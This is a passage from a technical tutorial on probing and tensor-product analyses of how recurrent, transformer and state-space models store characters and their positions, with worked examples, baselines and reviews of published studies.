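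Even this design left some positional information outside the position numbers. A weighted sum of the 720 meaning numbers predicted how far a token was into its sentence with an $R^2$ of about 0.75 in the middle layers, while the position numbers gave only 0.06.

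## Training classifiers to read characters and positions

The weighted sum that Lequeu and colleagues used to predict a token's place in its sentence is a probe. A probe uses all coordinates of a state to predict one chosen property, so it can find position in directions that a two-dimensional plot leaves out. It also gives a score on new words, but that score is hard to interpret. A probe can do well by predicting a position from the letter that usually stands there, or by using information that even an untrained encoder's states contain.

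### From states to a score

The researcher freezes the encoder, so that training changes only the probe's weights, then runs the encoder over a list of words and stores every state with a label. For the state at the r of "hart", the label could be the current letter (r), the letter two steps back (h), the position from the left (3) or from the right (2), or the word's length (4). The researcher trains a separate probe for each target. For a final state, the usual targets are the first letter, the second letter and so on. A formula fitted to the whole vector can instead test all positions at once.

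The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(y \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

Each row of $A$ produces a weighted sum of the state's coordinates for one class, such as one letter, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities. For 30 letters and a state of 200 numbers, the probe has 6,030 weights. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer, $\operatorname{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. With 1,000 hidden units, it has 230,000 weights and can memorise far more of its training data.

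A probe can predict position as a class or as a number. Linear regression can predict the number only if the hidden states change steadily along some direction. The circular position codes that Aitken and colleagues found don't change this way, but they suit a linear classifier, which can assign each position its own direction.

A frozen encoder produces the same four states every time it reads "hart". If the word occurs in both the training and the test data, the probe can score well on it by memorising those states. The data therefore has to be split by word type, with all copies of a word on one side. It is also safer to keep all inflected forms of a verb together, because a left-to-right encoder passes through identical states for the first five letters of "liebt" and "liebte".

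Reporting accuracy for each class is also useful. Few words have a tenth letter, so a probe that never recognises the tenth position can still score 95% overall.

### Memory signatures

Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018), in *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, used probes to measure how long character-level networks retain each letter. They trained GRUs and LSTMs to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works or in *Wall Street Journal* articles, froze them, and trained one probe for every combination of layer and delay. For example, the probe for layer 1 and delay 2 receives the first layer's state after "har" and is trained to output h, the letter two characters earlier. The memory signature is the table of accuracies by letter and delay.

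In a one-layer GRU trained on Shakespeare, recall fell steadily as the delay grew, and the decline differed between letters. How well the state preserved a letter had little to do with how well the network predicted it. For example, the state preserved q comparatively well although the network predicted it poorly, and preserved y only weakly although the network predicted it accurately. Koppula and colleagues suggest that this network doesn't need to store y.

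The result for q has another possible explanation. In English, q almost always comes before u and another vowel. After "que", a probe that recovers the u and the e from the state can guess the letter before them better than chance, even if the state has no trace of the q. Ruling this out would require comparing the probe with a second predictor that receives only the letters after the q.

Increasing the state from 80 to 640 numbers considerably improved recall of earlier letters and lowered the networks' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 15%. In four-layer language models, recall declined from the lowest layer to the highest. The upper layers may have discarded the letters or stored them in a form that is harder to read. Doubling the depth of the probes for layers 3 and 4 improved recall by less than 5%, which suggests that these layers discarded the letters, though an even stronger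 probe might have found more.

A speech recogniser showed the opposite trend. Its encoder processes audio and its decoder spells out the words. Recall of letters was much better from the encoder's last layer than from its first. A plausible reason is that a language model starts with letters and can transform them, whereas a speech encoder starts with only sound and has to extract the letters for its decoder.

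The signatures also changed with training data. After Koppula and colleagues retrained a Shakespeare network on 5% of the newspaper text, its signature looked more like that of a network trained on the newspaper from the start, including weaker memory for k, l and m. Its perplexity was 4.1, much closer to the newspaper network's 3.4 than to the original Shakespeare network's 6.8.

The comparisons between letters are more reliable than the absolute levels of recall, because the best probes had at least as many weights as the recurrent layer, and Koppula and colleagues report no comparison with random labels or untrained networks. Comparisons between state sizes are also less certain. The researchers chose the best probe separately for each network, so some of the gain could come from the probe.

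### State gradients

It is possible to measure memory without training a probe. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, calculated how much a small change in an input's embedding would change the network's state $\tau$ steps later. They averaged these derivatives over a text and applied an SVD:

$$\bar G_\tau = \operatorname{mean}_t \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_{t-\tau}} = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

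The columns of $V$ are directions in embedding space, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly a change along each direction affects the memory cell $c_t$. A large first singular value at a delay of ten means that changing the input along at least one direction still strongly affects the cell ten steps later.

Their experiments used an LSTM that predicts words. The singular values dropped sharply over the first five words or so, but some influence remained after more than 20. The largest value fell more slowly than their sum, so memory became more selective with time. For the current word, pronouns had the strongest effect on the cell, with a largest singular value of 1.95, compared with 1.66 for nouns and 1.44 for adverbs.

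The same matrix can track a single distinction. Let $d$ be the difference between the average embeddings of two classes, scaled to length 1. Its relative memory is

$$m_\tau = \frac{\lVert \bar G_\tau d\rVert}{\sigma_1},$$

which is 1 if no other distinction has a stronger effect. In their main model, the difference between singular and plural nouns scored slightly higher for the current word, and the difference between common nouns and names scored higher at all later delays. For a character encoder, $d$ could separate vowels from consonants, or just a from e.

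These results don't depend on a trained classifier, which could inflate them, but gradients have other limitations. They can't measure memory for position, because position isn't an input and so has no embedding to change. Averaging can also hide an effect. If changing a letter raises a coordinate in half of the words and lowers it equally in the other half, the mean derivative is zero even though the letter affects the state every time. Finally, a derivative describes the effect of tiny changes, and the network's squashing functions may make the effect of a large change, such as replacing a with e, quite different.

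### When 90% means little

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with several baselines. The lowest is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. If a probe predicts whether a letter is the last one in its word, and all words have ten letters, always answering "no" is correct 90% of the time.

Another baseline predicts position from the letter alone. Suppose a sample has 100 characters in each of four positions, and each of four letters appears 90 times out of 100 in a different position. A probe can then predict position with 90% accuracy even if the encoder stores only the letter, whereas guessing gives 25%. A stricter baseline also receives the neighbouring letters, because the hidden states contain context too.

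The third baseline is an untrained encoder with the same architecture. Random weights transform the input but rarely remove all its information, and an untrained network's hidden state already changes as it reads through a word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made this comparison using ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. Linear probes for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

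The invented numbers below show how these baselines change what a good score means. Each predictor guesses a letter's position, counted from the left, among the first four letters of longer words. Each is trained and tested separately on natural words and on a balanced sample.

| Predictor (invented accuracies) | Natural words | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Most common place | 25% | 25% |
| Current letter | 70% | 25% |
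| Current letter and both neighbours | 86% | 58% |
| States of an untrained encoder | 89% | 78% |
| States of the trained encoder | 90% | 80% |

On natural words, the probe predicts position with 90% accuracy, against a baseline of 25%, but three adjacent letters are enough to achieve most of that accuracy. The balanced sample shows that the hidden states contain more information about position than the adjacent letters do. The adjacent letters still beat 25% there because the edge of the word identifies the first letter. However, the untrained encoder scores almost as well as the trained one, so there is little evidence that the network learned to track position during training.

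### Random labels

A powerful probe can also memorise the answers. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe again. In this control task, "cat" might always be a preposition and "run" always an adjective. The probe can label new sentences correctly only by identifying each word and recalling its memorised label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

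| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, didn't help, but a tiny hidden layer did. The linear probe on the untrained LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, so their nearly equal accuracies probably have different sources. The probe on the untrained network could rely more on recognising individual words.

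This control needs adjusting for characters. If each of 30 letters gets a random label, any probe that can identify the letter can learn the labels, so even a well-designed probe will score close to 100% on the control. Assigning a random position to each three-letter sequence would test memorisation harder, because a word list contains thousands of these sequences.

Random labels can also test whether a probe relies on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning, when copied into another run, will let that run solve a task it would otherwise fail. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, and another shuffles the real labels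 among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the shuffled-label control. Shuffling letter labels among states at the same position would similarly show whether a letter probe merely guesses the letters that are common at each position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It found 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels with the method that was least able to learn a task by itself in the paper's other tests. Random word labels are easier to learn from a representation that clearly identifies words, so low selectivity may be partly due to the hidden states.

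### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data or how complicated a probe it takes to reach a given accuracy. They imagine that two people both have the hidden states but only one has the labels, and ask how many bits it takes to send the labels to the other person. In their online code, the sender transmits the first few labels without compression. Both people then train the same probe on those labels, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For $K$ classes and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$, the total is

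$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{m\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $q_{j-1}$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label after training on the first $j-1$ blocks.

In an invented example, 800 labels are split equally among four positions. Encoding them without a probe takes 2 bits per label, or 1,600 bits in total.

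| Labels | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 390 | 700 |

A probe can learn position from encoder A's states with 100 examples but needs about 400 with encoder B's. Both probes predict equally well by the last block, so comparing only their final accuracy would miss this difference.

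Another version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. The two versions gave similar results when Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with random parts of speech. On ELMo's word vectors, the probe was more accurate for the random labels (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. Ranking the tasks by accuracy put the random one above the real one in eight of ten probe designs, while ranking them by code length gave the correct order in all ten.

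Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another set of experiments, the probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the word vectors. The code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. For a character encoder, this comparison would be more informative than a more precise accuracy figure, but it would still need a balanced sample, because the code will also be short if positions can be predicted from the letters.

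### Should a probe be as simple as possible?

The argument for linear probes is that more powerful ones can compute features that the network hasn't computed. Hewitt and Liang found that their larger probe often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names. They suspect that it detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them, which the linear probe was less able to do. If a decoder can spell out a whole word from the final state, the state must contain every letter and its position, and in principle a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data will find them. The probe's success would then add nothing to what the decoder's success already showed.

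*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues, by contrast, that the best probe for estimating how much information the states contain is the one that predicts most accurately. Suppose a character is equally likely to be in any of four positions, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about its position. If a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 1.2 bits per label on new words, the states contain at least 0.8 bits about position. If a larger probe's cross-entropy is only 0.5 bits, they contain at least 1.5, and there is no reason to prefer the lower estimate. The study therefore trained 50 deep probes of varying size for each estimate and kept the best. It also compared the results with those from vectors that identify the word but contain no context, similar to the letter-only baseline above.

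*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reduced the disagreement between the two camps by arguing that random labels and random representations are equivalent controls. It recommended judging probes by their advantage over such a control instead of their raw prediction error. Voita and Titov avoided choosing a probe size by including the probe's complexity in the score.

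I would expect the right choice to depend on the claim being tested.

 

The joint unit in the previous section has the values 1 and 4 for the first place and 2 and 3 for the second. A linear probe can apply only one threshold to that unit, so it classifies at most three of the four cases correctly, while a probe with a small hidden layer classifies all four correctly. The linear probe's failure matters if the decoder scores states with a dot product, which has the same limit, but not if it scores them with a small network, as the decoder of Bahdanau and colleagues does. It therefore makes sense to use a probe about as powerful as the part of the decoder that reads the states. Even then, a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the states lack the information, because linear probes fail on some small GRUs that repeat their input correctly.

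### Spelling in token vectors

Probes can also test whether large language models store letters. These models read tokens, so the word "peace" may reach the model as a single vector, with no letters in the input. Yet they can often spell their tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, trained a non-linear probe for each letter of the alphabet to tell from a token's vector whether the token contains that letter. The probes did well wherever the letter stood in the token and however common or long the token was.

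Token length can inflate such results, because a ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one. A probe that detects only length would therefore beat chance. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) removes this shortcut by matching the length distributions of tokens with and without the letter.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers who sign as MW and JB found that linear probes did almost as well as the non-linear ones on the vectors of GPT-J, an open language model. They also trained 26 linear probes for the first letter. Choosing the probe whose weights point in the direction closest to the token's vector gave the correct first letter for 98.7% of tokens, while GPT-J itself got 96.7% right when prompted. They tested the first-letter probes on all 46,893 tokens made up of letters, apparently including those used for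 training, so accuracy on unseen tokens may be lower.

GPT-J still named the right first letter for about 94.5% of tokens after the component along the correct letter's probe direction was removed from each token's vector. That direction predicts the letter almost perfectly, but removing it hardly affected the model. When the component was reversed instead, 25% of answers were wrong, and most of the wrong answers named another letter of the token.

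Evidence on later letters is less consistent. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained separate non-linear probes for the first to fifth letters because a linear classifier couldn't extract them. This conflicts with the results for GPT-J, perhaps because the models, targets or training differed. According to the review of earlier work in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), token vectors only partially encode letters after the first, and models reconstruct these letters in their middle and upper layers. A probe on the token vectors alone would therefore underestimate how well the model can spell.

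### Position and memory in recent recurrent models

Recurrent language models usually receive no position vectors and don't seem to need them. *RWKV-X* (2025), which describes a hybrid of recurrence and attention, reports a validation loss of 3.08 without position encodings and 3.10 or 3.11 with them. The paper infers that recurrence already supplies enough information about position. This evidence is indirect, since predicting the next token may not require much information about position. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) proves that a three-layer network of a related type can track position modulo $2n$ and the last $2n$ tokens, but the proof uses hand-chosen weights and doesn't show that trained models do this.

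Transformers differ in this respect depending on how they receive position information. Lequeu and colleagues trained probes to predict a token's place in the whole text. The $R^2$ was 0.99 in the lowest layers of an encoder that adds position vectors to its input, but never exceeded 0.32 in one that applies position only when computing attention.

The most direct recent test of a position-like quantity is *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026), which trained simple recurrent networks to repeat a string of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. The hidden states during output varied most with the symbol the network was writing, so Dräger subtracted each symbol's average state. A linear readout from the first two principal components of the residual states predicted the number of remaining steps on new strings, with an $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.98 across five networks.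 In every network, this readout beat those from all 32 random two-dimensional projections.

Because all strings have eight symbols, the number of remaining steps determines both the place within the current copy and the number of copies left. The readout therefore can't show whether the network keeps one countdown or two separate counts. Telling these apart would require strings of different lengths.

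Two studies of Mamba-130M, a small state-space language model, show how much a negative result can depend on the probe. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a probe on the final recurrent state to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It classified all 1,043 test sentences as grammatical, which is 69% accurate but no better than ignoring the input. The states for different sentences pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, and Wagh and Singh conclude that the probe had effectively received a constant input.

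The probe's failure doesn't show that the state held no information. Vectors with a large shared mean look almost identical until that mean is subtracted, and the probe's normalisation leaves it in place because it rescales each vector separately. The probe also received only the average of the 16 numbers that the state holds for each channel. Even so, a probe on the same kind of state identified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy.

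Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, recovered far more from the same model. They kept Mamba frozen, passed its complete state to a second copy and trained that copy to write out the original text. The overlap score between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 and 66.6 for 256. The scores for short texts are weak evidence about recurrent memory, because the second copy also received a separate buffer of recent inputs. The second copy is also a pretrained language model, so it can guess some missing words, but guessing is unlikely to account for most of a 128-token text.

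Numbers were especially hard to recover. In texts of 256 tokens, the reconstructions omitted 51% of them with the smallest model and 23% with one about ten times as large. Hossain and colleagues link this to how rarely individual numbers occur in the training data. The letter q was also rare in Koppula and colleagues' Shakespeare network but left a strong trace, so rarity alone doesn't determine what a recurrent network forgets. Hossain and colleagues' study is inconsistent about position. According to the text, the model forgets early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but according to the caption of the relevant plot, later positions have more errors.

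Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, applied a method related to state gradients to larger Mamba models. They averaged the derivatives of the model's final layer with respect to its recurrent state and used the result to translate a state into a ranking of words. After a list of 80 words, about seven earlier words ranked in the top five in at least one layer. This count depends on how many layers are examined. For Mamba-2, it rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when they examined 63 layers instead of 23. As a control, they shuffled the state's coordinates before translating it. In Mamba-2, a readout that combined the state with the layers' ordinary outputs then recovered known concepts less well on all six types of task.

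Probes can also help locate the cause of a failure. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name to look up, followed by a long phone book. The models often failed, even though the name came first. Marking the entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. To test whether the models failed at storing the information or at retrieving it, Yarden et al. replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes to read the right profession from the recurrent state after the entry had passed. The probes did better, and succeeded in earlier layers, when the entry was marked. The unmarked information was therefore already harder to find in the state before the model had to answer.

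Further probes traced the problem to the gates that control what enters the state. Without the mark, a token's vector took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the token belonged to the right entry, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the phone number's ten digits from a marked run into an unmarked one, accuracy rose almost to the marked run's level.

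## Fitting explicit formulas to the final state

One probe on the final state for "hart" may find that the third letter is r, and another that the second letter from the end is r. Both probes can succeed on any state that stores the whole word, so their success doesn't show how the encoder represents position. To find out, researchers write a formula that builds the entire vector from the letters and their positions, and fit it to the encoder's states. They then give the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's and check whether it still produces the right output. Counting from the left and counting from the right lead to different formulas, and often only one of them fits.

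### Building a vector from letters and places

The formula is a tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s to explain how a neural network could represent structures made of symbols. Each symbol is a filler, each place it can occupy is a role, and every filler and role has its own vector.

Suppose the alphabet consists of a, r and t, with these filler vectors:

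$$a = (1, 0), \qquad r = (0, 1), \qquad t = (1, 1).$$

Adding the three vectors gives (2, 2) for "art", but also for "rat" and "tar", so a plain sum loses the order. To keep it, we need a vector for each place:

$$p_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad p_2 = (1, 1, 0), \qquad p_3 = (1, 1, 1).$$

The tensor product binds a letter to a place by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a matrix with two rows and three columns. The representation of a string is the sum of these matrices. For "art", it is

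$$a \otimes p_1 + r \otimes p_2 + t \otimes p_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For "rat", the rows are (2, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1), so the two words now have different representations.

Recovering a letter from the sum is called unbinding. To read the second place, we need a vector $u_2$ whose dot product is 1 with $p_2$ and 0 with $p_1$ and $p_3$. The vector (0, 1, −1) meets these conditions, and multiplying the matrix for "art" by it gives

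$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is r. The multiplication turns each letter's matrix back into the letter's vector, scaled by the dot product of its role vector with $u_2$. That factor is 1 for r and 0 for a and t. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) do the same for the first and third places and give a and t.

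Unbinding every place exactly requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose they had only two numbers each, with $p_1 = (1, 0)$, $p_2 = (0, 1)$ and $p_3 = (1, 1)$. Since $p_3$ is the sum of the other two, any vector whose dot product is 0 with both $p_1$ and $p_2$ also gives 0 with $p_3$, so no vector can single out the third place. Some strings also have identical representations. For example, "aat" and "tta" both have the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). Exact unbinding therefore requires role vectors with at least as many numbers as there are roles. With fewer, unbinding is only approximate, though it can still be accurate enough to identify most letters.

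A real encoder's state is a list of, say, 64 numbers, and training has no reason to arrange them like the matrix above. The formula therefore lists the matrix's numbers in a single column and applies a linear map:

$$\hat h = W \operatorname{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_{x_i} \otimes p_{\rho(i)}\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_{x_i}$ is the vector for the $i$-th letter, $\rho(i)$ is that letter's role, and $W$ and $b$ resize, rotate, stretch and shift the result. So each combination of letter and role adds a fixed vector to the state.

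### Rival role schemes

To use the formula, the researcher must decide what counts as a letter's role. The table lists the main options and the number of roles each needs for strings of up to six letters from a 26-letter alphabet.

| Role scheme | Role of the r in "hart" | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | third | 6 |
| Right-to-left | second from the end | 6 |
| Two-sided | third, and second from the end | 21 |
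| Neighbours | between a and t | 729 |
| Bag of letters | somewhere in the word | 1 |

The bag of letters ignores order and serves as a baseline.

These schemes make different predictions about the states. Take the German words "hart" and "zart" ("tender"), and "hecke" and "zecke" ("hedge" and "tick", without their capitals). If roles count from the left, the states have to satisfy

$$h_{\text{hart}} - h_{\text{hecke}} + h_{\text{zecke}} = h_{\text{zart}}.$$

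The letters "ecke" cancel, and so does the h in first place, leaving z in first place followed by "art". If roles count from the right, the h is fourth from the end in "hart" but fifth in "hecke", so the two no longer cancel and the equation generally fails. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that constraints like this one severely limit which encoders a given formula can fit, so a good fit is informative.

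### Fitting the formula and replacing the encoder

The researcher first collects the frozen encoder's final states for the training strings. For one role scheme at a time, the next step is to find the letter vectors, role vectors, $W$ and $b$ that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{\text{strings}} \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

The formula multiplies unknown letter vectors by unknown role vectors, so this least-squares problem can't be solved in one step, as ordinary regression can. Researchers solve it by gradient descent, as they do when training the network.

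They then compute $\hat h$ for new strings and give it to the decoder in place of the encoder's vector, without further training. The substitution accuracy is the share of strings for which the decoder's entire output is correct. TPDN (tensor product decomposition network), TPE (tensor product encoder) and DISCOVER are versions of this method.

Substitution accuracy is more useful here than squared error, because variance is a poor measure of what the decoder uses. However, substitution accuracy can't detect errors in information that the decoder doesn't use.

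### Digit strings in 2018

In the 2018 study that introduced the method, McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs with 60-dimensional hidden states on strings of one to six digits. Each network learned to repeat the string, reverse it, interleave it (take digits alternately from the left and right ends) or sort it. The table gives the average substitution accuracy of five networks per task, all with encoders and decoders that run in one direction.

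| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Two-sided | Neighbours | Bag of digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

The encoders all read from left to right, but the best one-sided scheme depends on the task. Counting from the left works fairly well for repeating but hardly at all for reversing, where the decoder has to start with the last digit. Interleaving needs counts from both the left and the right. For sorting, the order of the input doesn't matter, and a bag of digits does nearly as well as any other scheme.

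Two-sided roles fit best for repeating, even though a left-to-right encoder has no information about how many digits are still to come. This is possible because the final state comes after the last digit. The network updates its state once after reading the r of "hart" and six times after reading the r of "härtestem". Each update can change what earlier letters contribute, for instance by shrinking it, so the contribution of an r in third place can also depend on its distance from the end.

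McCoy and colleagues also varied the size of the role vectors for a network that reverses strings. With six numbers per role, as many as there are places, substitution accuracy was 99%. It fell to 67% with five numbers and 37% with four, even though they lengthened the digit vectors to keep the matrix size at 60. This drop would be expected if the network needs six independent roles. Without the linear map, no combination of sizes got more than 0.1% of strings right.

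The method failed on networks in which both encoder and decoder were bidirectional. On the repeating task, no role scheme got above 18%. These networks repeated only 83% of strings correctly with their own encoder, so they may never have learned a consistent code for order. Alternatively, they may have used roles that nobody tried, or a code that isn't a tensor product representation. Because the analyst has to supply the role scheme, a failed fit doesn't show which explanation is correct.

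Mixing encoders and decoders showed that the problem came mainly from the decoder. With two-sided roles, a bidirectional encoder and one-directional decoder reached 92%, whereas a one-directional encoder and bidirectional decoder reached only 40%. When McCoy and colleagues combined a left-to-right encoder with a decoder that builds its output as a branching tree, left-to-right roles reached 5% and roles based on position in the tree reached 88%. These results support Aharoni and Goldberg's idea that the decoder's requirements shape what the encoder stores, though none of these decoders used attention.

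The 2018 study also covered four published sentence encoders. They have no decoder that writes out the sentence, so the researchers checked whether classifiers trained on the original vectors gave the same answers for the formula's vectors. For InferSent, a bidirectional LSTM, the answers matched 77% of the time when the formula used a bag of words and 79% when it used left-to-right roles, averaged over three tasks. On a fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 71% and 77%. No scheme worked well for the Skip-thought encoder.

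McCoy and colleagues suggest that these encoders mostly store a bag of words plus some incomplete information about order. The three easier tasks are weak evidence about order, because a classifier that doesn't use word order can't show whether the vector contains it. Comparing sentences that differ by a single word, as with "hart" and "zart" above, did reveal some sensitivity to order.

### Letters and four architectures in 2026

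McCoy and colleagues' 2026 study used strings of one to six letters from the whole alphabet and four types of network. The GRUs now had 64-number states. The multilayer perceptrons received all the letters at once, without recurrence. The standard transformers gave the decoder one vector per letter, and the "bottleneck" transformers gave it only the vector at the first letter, which therefore had to represent the entire string. The researchers trained ten networks of each type to copy, ten to reverse and ten to interleave.

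Two-sided roles fitted all 12 combinations of architecture and task well. Average substitution accuracy was 97.3% for bottleneck transformers that reverse strings and above 99% for the other 11. Among the ten reversing GRUs, the lowest accuracy was 99.98%. The standard transformers are the least demanding test, because each of their vectors probably needs to represent only its own letter.

The 729 neighbour roles, the largest set, fitted worse than the 21 two-sided roles in every combination, even though they gave the formula more numbers to adjust. Missing information is unlikely to explain this, since a short random string can nearly always be reconstructed from its letters and their neighbours. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because all role vectors had 20 numbers, almost enough for 21 independent roles but far too few for 729.

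When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a bag of letters fitted them at least reasonably well. Two-sided roles still did better for most architectures, so these networks retained some information about order that sorting doesn't require. Neighbour roles fitted the GRUs best, at 93.5%. None of the schemes fully describes these states, and McCoy and colleagues suggest the networks might combine several kinds of role or use the formula's structure only roughly.

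The near-perfect results for two-sided roles don't prove that the networks use them, because a formula with two-sided roles can also represent a simpler scheme. For example, if it gives the same vector to "third, and second from the end" and "third, and fourth from the end", and does the same for every other position, it encodes only the position from the left. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well as two-sided ones for the reversing GRUs, so these networks may hardly use the position from the left. One could test this by merging roles step by step and refitting the formula until the accuracy drops. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this, because they wanted to know whether any tensor product formula fits, not which one is the simplest.

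McCoy and colleagues also applied the method to large language models. A separately trained decoder had to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's vector for the full stop after it. The decoder got 71% of sentences right with the real vectors from the middle layer, but 96% with vectors from a two-sided formula. They explain that the real vectors follow the formula only approximately, so the formula removes noise. That is plausible, but it also means that high substitution accuracy doesn't guarantee a faithful description. The simplified models of Friedman and colleagues had the same problem.

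Per-character states can be studied in the same way. In GPT-OSS, formulas that represented each vector using only its own token fitted less well than the best formulas that also included all earlier tokens. An inflection encoder's states would presumably need such a formula too, because they also contain context. Comparing role schemes could then show whether Aharoni and Goldberg's soft-attention encoder encodes position as a count from the left or as a fraction of the word's length, which their plots don't settle.

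### Probes built from a fitted formula

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, showed that a fitted formula also provides a probe for every position. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs to copy or reverse strings of six symbols from an inventory of 20. On average, the formula had a substitution accuracy of 99.97% and an $R^2$ of 0.94. The lowest $R^2$ was 0.83, for a simple recurrent network that reverses strings. Its decoder still made no errors with the formula's vectors, so this task didn't require the 17% of the variance that the formula missed. Because every string has six symbols, these fits can't show whether the networks count from the left or from the right.

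To build the probe for place $j$, Zhang and McCoy undo the linear map, unbind the place and compare the result with each letter's vector:

$$\operatorname{vec}(\hat T) = W^{+}(h - b), \qquad \text{score}_j(x) = f_x^\top\, \hat T\, u_j.$$

The letter with the highest score is the prediction. Every step is linear, so the result is an ordinary linear probe, except that its weights come from the formula instead of separate training.

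The inverse $W^{+}$ is the difficult step. The matrix $\hat T$ has 4,096 numbers and a GRU's state has only 256, so many different matrices would produce the same state. Zhang and McCoy use an approximate inverse that dampens directions in which $W$ is nearly zero. They found it crucial to set the amount of damping correctly, and they have no principled explanation for why the inversion works as well as it does.

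The table compares trained and constructed probes on the GRU and the LSTM that reverse strings. Places count from the left.

| Place | GRU, trained | GRU, constructed | LSTM, trained | LSTM, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 57.3% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 3 | 91.5% | 84.7% | 75.4% | 68.2% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 97.3% | 87.1% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
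| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constructed probes do well and poorly at the same positions as the trained probes, and trail them by at most about 13 points across all networks and positions. There would be little reason to expect this match if the formula were only a convenient summary that happened to work with the decoder.

The information is present despite the low scores, because both decoders reverse every test string correctly. The GRU's probes do worst on the first symbol, which the decoder writes last. In the GRU and LSTM that copy strings, the probes do worst on positions in the second half, which the decoder also writes late. Perhaps the encoder stores late-written symbols more weakly, so the variation that the formula doesn't explain obscures them.

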